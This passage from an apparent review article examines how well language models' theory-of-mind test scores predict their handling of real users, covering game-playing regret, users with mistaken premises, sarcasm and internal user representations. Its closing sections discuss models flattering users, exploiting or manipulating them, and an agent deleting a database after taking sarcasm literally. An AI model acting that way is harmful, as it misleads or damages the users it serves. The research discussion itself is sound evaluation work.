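In their simplest experiment, a model plays Rock, Paper, Scissors for 100 rounds against a partner that always makes the same move. A win adds one point, a draw adds nothing and a loss subtracts one point. If the partner always plays Rock, a player who always chooses Paper earns 100 points. A player who chooses at random earns about zero, so its regret is about one point per round. The researchers also had each model predict its partner's moves, and calculated what its regret would have been if it had acted on those predictions.

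| Player | Correct predictions | Actual regret per round | Regret if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Llama 2 70B | 97% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 97% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled 32B | 64% | 0.07 | 0.54 |

Llama 2 predicted nearly all of its opponent's moves but played barely better than random. Random play is sound against an unknown opponent because nobody can exploit it, but it makes little sense against someone who has just played Rock fifty times in a row.

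By contrast, DeepSeek-R1 Distilled, a reasoning model, played almost perfectly but predicted only 64 percent of its partner's moves. Its performance was less consistent with partners that reacted to its moves. It did better than the simple learning program in one cooperative game, but much worse in Rock, Paper, Scissors and in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player can cooperate with the other or betray them.

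These partners are far simpler than any user, and regret depends on more than theory of mind. When the researchers told Llama 3 70B what its partner would play next, it still lost 0.24 points per round, three times as much as the simple program. The model no longer had to predict its partner's move, so the remaining errors must have had another cause. Riemer and colleagues think the model had difficulty reasoning over a long record of earlier rounds.

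They also argue that researchers can assume that people act on their predictions, but not that models do. This may overestimate people, since many of Sullivan and colleagues' participants knew what Frank thought and still called his joke a lie. The experiments still show why a developer should not infer how a model will treat a speaker from its answers to questions about that speaker.

### When the user is mistaken

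Users often ask for something that will not solve their problem. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, describe a programmer who sees an error message about a missing module and asks an assistant to reinstall the software package. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different Python environment, which has its own set of packages. Reinstalling the package would follow the user's request without fixing the error.

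Ruan and colleagues examined real conversations between programmers and coding agents, and judged about 47 percent of the instructions to be incomplete or incorrect. The agents recognised the problem and adapted in only 19 percent of these cases. In most of the others, they followed the instruction literally or only asked for clarification. Asking can be the right response, so 19 percent probably understates how often the agents behaved sensibly.

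The researchers then built a test from 390 invented cases in software, education, culture and personal preferences. In each, the user's request rests on a mistaken belief. The models had to propose a solution, either with no special instruction or after inferring what the user believed and what sort of person the user was. In a further condition, they also read ten turns of earlier conversation. The table gives average solution scores out of 100 across the four subjects.

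| Model | No special instruction | Instructed to infer the user's beliefs | Same instruction, with ten turns of history |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24 | 37 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 33 | 38 | 69 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42 | 48 | 62 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 20 | 31 | 62 |

These models are much newer than those in the irony studies, and they still gave better solutions when explicitly told to consider the user's beliefs. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged only 26 with a general instruction to reason step by step, so more reasoning alone does not explain the gain. Supplying beliefs and profiles from other cases lowered the average score of every model tested.

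The instruction may also have worked as a hint, because telling a model to work out what the user believes suggests that the belief may be wrong. The history made an even larger difference. Without it, a model often had little evidence of the real problem, so some of the low scores reflect missing information rather than a failure to reason about the user. Language models wrote much of the material, and Qwen3.8-27B marked all the answers, including its own. Its marks for solutions agreed with human experts' marks about 83 percent of the time.

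Ruan and colleagues call one typical error "premise-blind repair". In their example, a cook tries to dissolve sesame paste in boiling water as if it were a stock cube. One model, InternLM, suggested adding egg yolk or cornstarch to make the mixture hold together. GPT-5 explained that the paste should not go into the pot at all. A coding assistant would make the same kind of error if it helped the sincere programmer release the software but didn't mention the crash.

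An irony test cannot reveal this weakness, because the person asking the questions is not mistaken about anything. The model may have to interpret Ann's mother and the old lady in the garden, but neither is asking it for help.

### Do better scores make a better assistant?

Wang and colleagues criticise children's theory-of-mind tests for being poorly documented and for often treating the respondent as a passive observer. They cite a review in which 17 of 23 classic tests did so. In a survey of 21 papers on language models, 12 treated the model as a passive observer and only three gave it an active part.

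In a conversation, people get repeated chances to correct a misunderstanding. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest measuring how a model's understanding improves with feedback, for example by counting the turns it needs to reach an accurate inference. An assistant that at first took "Great, that fixed everything" literally but corrected itself after the next message would get some credit on this measure, while on a clinical test its answer would be marked wrong.

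They also question whether users always want a model to display more theory of mind. People using a navigation system mostly want reliable directions. A system that guesses users' intentions too accurately may feel intrusive, and one that mirrors their emotions too well may seem manipulative. These predictions are reasonable, but the article reports no experiments that test them.

Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, tested more directly whether improvements carry over from stories to users. They applied four methods for improving theory of mind to GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B:

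- a prompt that tells the model to anticipate the user's needs and likely follow-up questions
- a prompt that tells it to consider what the user knows and wants
- further training on theory-of-mind stories with correct answers
- reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers to such stories (Llama only)

The researchers rewrote the training stories in the first person, so the model read about what "I" did and thought. They then tested the models on conversations about mathematics, physics and moral questions, on coding and document editing with a user, and on two sets of emotional support conversations. The table compares each original model with its best modified version.

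| Test | Llama 3.1 8B: original | Llama 3.1 8B: best modified | GPT-4o: original | GPT-4o: best modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory-of-mind stories (HiToM) | 33.5% | 38.8% | 49.0% | 52.0% |
| Conversations about academic and moral questions | 71.4% | 71.0% | 83.2% | 83.4% |
| Mental health counselling | 7.37 | 7.49 | 7.37 | 7.58 |
| Emotional support | 7.45 | 7.53 | 7.36 | 7.54 |

No method led to a statistically significant improvement on the academic questions, coding or editing. Some versions did worse. For example, Llama's physics score fell by nearly seven percentage points after the model was trained on stories with correct answers.

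The results for emotional support were better but mixed. Both prompts significantly raised GPT-4o's overall scores on both sets of conversations. The prompt about the user's knowledge and wishes did the same for Llama. But Llama's two trained versions scored significantly lower overall than the original on one of the sets, and their ethics scores fell on both.

The benefits may not have come from theory of mind. The prompt about anticipating needs also included an instruction to keep a "helpful, engaging, and supportive tone", which could raise an empathy score by itself. Comparing it with a prompt that included only the instruction to use a supportive tone would help separate the two explanations.

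Gong and colleagues also recruited 100 people online, 50 for each family of models. Each participant chose one of six problems, such as a breakup or poor sleep, and discussed it for three rounds. In each round, participants ranked anonymous replies from every version of the model, and the conversation continued from the reply they ranked first.

For GPT-4o, the average ranks ranged from 2.43 for the best version to 2.56 for the worst, with the original at 2.53. For Llama, they ranged from 2.88 to 3.09. Neither set of differences was statistically significant (p = 0.52 and p = 0.94). The researchers calculated that the groups were large enough to reveal even fairly weak agreement among participants about which version was best.

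In their comments, some participants complained that models offered solutions without first asking questions, or repeated advice they had already tried. Others thought it excessive to recommend a crisis line because somebody had mentioned feeling down. But participants did not necessarily talk to the same version throughout a conversation, since the best reply in each round could come from a different one. The study could therefore have missed benefits that build up as a model receives more information about somebody.

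The scores on the theory-of-mind stories also limit what we can conclude. GPT-4o improved by only about three percentage points on HiToM, so there was little improvement that could have benefited users. On a second set of stories, the prompt about the user's knowledge and wishes appears to have slightly lowered both models' scores. Llama's results after reinforcement learning are more informative. Its score on the second set rose from 61 to 81 percent, but it did not improve significantly on the practical tasks, and its ethics scores in emotional support fell.

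This experiment tests whether raising one model's score makes that model more useful, not whether models with higher scores generally serve users better. Coaching a student for a vocabulary test may do little for their reading, even if students with large vocabularies usually read well. To find out whether irony scores predict how well models understand users, researchers would have to measure both in many models and control for general ability.

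Training on cases that involve users may work better than training on stories. Ruan and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on thousands of conversations with mistaken users, rewarding it for identifying the users' beliefs and for solving their problems. Its solution scores rose by 8 to 11 points when it could read ten turns of history. But the test cases were much like the training cases, and the training rewarded good solutions directly, so better inferences about beliefs may explain only part of the gain.

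### What a model represents about its user

A user model is what a language model infers about the person it is talking to. Researchers can look for one inside the network instead of relying on the model's answers. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) describes a prototype dashboard based on probes that read a chatbot's internal representation of the user. The researchers also steered the chatbot by altering that representation.

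The method could reveal assumptions that a chatbot never states. For example, if a coding assistant represented the programmer as a beginner, it might explain the fix too simply without saying why.

The study covers only one model and trained its probes on artificial conversations. The steering assumed that the model represents each attribute independently, and the dashboard was tried by a small, highly educated group. A lasting attribute also differs from a passing thought, so even a perfect reading of how experienced the programmer is would not reveal whether they had seen the crash.

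To learn how well a model understands its user, researchers would need to find its internal representation of what the user currently believes. Sahin and colleagues, among others, have traced how models handle the beliefs of story characters, but those results do not show that the same mechanisms track a user's beliefs through a conversation. Researchers could test this by giving an open model two conversations that differ only in whether the user has seen the crash, then swapping the relevant internal states between them and checking whether the model's interpretation of "Great, that fixed everything" changes too.

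### When the user is sarcastic

Misreading sarcasm is riskier for an assistant that can act. *Sarc7* (2025), which tests models on seven types of sarcasm, warns that an AI collaborator might carry out a sarcastic command. A frustrated programmer might write, "Sure, why not delete the whole database while you're at it?" A chatbot that took this literally would give a strange answer, but an agent with access to the database could delete it. Gu and colleagues also list taking sarcasm literally among the ways a conversational model could go badly wrong.

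A classification test does not measure this risk very well. A model that labels the remark about the database correctly might still miss the sarcasm in the middle of a long task. Another might take the remark literally and still refuse, because deleting a database is dangerous whatever the user meant.

Many sarcasm tests also leave out the conversation. *World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents* reports using only single sentences, so it did not test sarcasm that depends on earlier dialogue or on the relationship between the speakers. Its system is also prone to miss sarcasm when the literal meaning fits normal expectations. For example, an assistant that did not know a program had crashed might take "Great, that fixed everything" literally.

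Some researchers have studied how models reply to indirect or non-literal remarks, as well as how they interpret them. Wang and colleagues cite 2024 work by Yerukola and colleagues as a step towards testing functional theory of mind in this way. A good reply is closer to what a user needs than a correct label, though an agent's actions also matter.

A test with ironic users could keep the programmer's message the same while varying whether the program still crashes and whether the programmer has seen the result. The assistant would have tools to run the program and close the task, and nobody would mention sarcasm. Researchers would record whether the assistant checked the program, reopened the task or moved on.

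If the program works, the assistant should accept the thanks. If it crashes and the programmer has seen this, the assistant should try another repair without announcing the crash. If the programmer has not seen it, the assistant should report the crash first. An assistant that follows the mismatch rule would treat both crashes alike. Testers could also use the working program to measure how often an assistant mistakes sincere thanks for sarcasm, which could annoy users even if the assistant never misses a real complaint.

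### What a developer could conclude

Suppose a developer's model gets nearly every item right on an irony test, but users complain that it takes their sarcasm literally. The high score was not a good reason to expect no complaints, but it is some evidence that the model can interpret such remarks. The developer might therefore first check whether the model had the facts it needed, and then try prompting it to consider what the user has seen. Reminders helped greatly in SimpleToM, at least with predictions of behaviour.

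A low score is a reason to test the model with sarcastic users, particularly if the model fails on several sets of stories and with different wordings. If a model cannot recognise sarcasm when the story states all the facts, it will probably struggle when it has to infer them. But the score might also reflect caution or an unusual reading of the question, as GPT-4's faux pas score did. Even a real weakness may do little harm if the assistant routinely checks its work before closing a task.

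Flattery, or telling users what they want to hear, is harder to connect with irony scores. A model might praise a bad plan because it fails to detect the plan's flaws, or because its training rewarded agreement. Recognising what somebody hopes to hear could help a model flatter them or deliver bad news tactfully. Irony tests do not measure which of these a model will do, because the characters in the stories are not seeking its approval.

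A developer could investigate flattery by asking the model to assess the same plan twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's. If the model criticises the plan only when it is presented as a stranger's, failure to notice the faults probably doesn't explain its praise for the user. Premise-blind repair needs a similar check, because an assistant may accept a user's mistaken premise either to please the user or because it didn't notice the mistake.

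Irony scores are also a poor measure of manipulation. To manipulate somebody, a model has to influence what the person does, while irony tests only require it to interpret a remark. Riemer and colleagues accept that people won't want to be exploited by a model whose interests conflict with theirs, and argue that this makes it more important to measure functional theory of mind. The reasoning model they tested took full advantage of partners that always made the same move, even though it often mispredicted those moves. Developers should therefore not treat a low score on questions about other people's thoughts as evidence that a model cannot exploit its users, nor does a high score show that it will try to. A test of manipulation would have to give the model something to gain from changing a user's decision, and measure whether the decision changes and whether the user is worse off.
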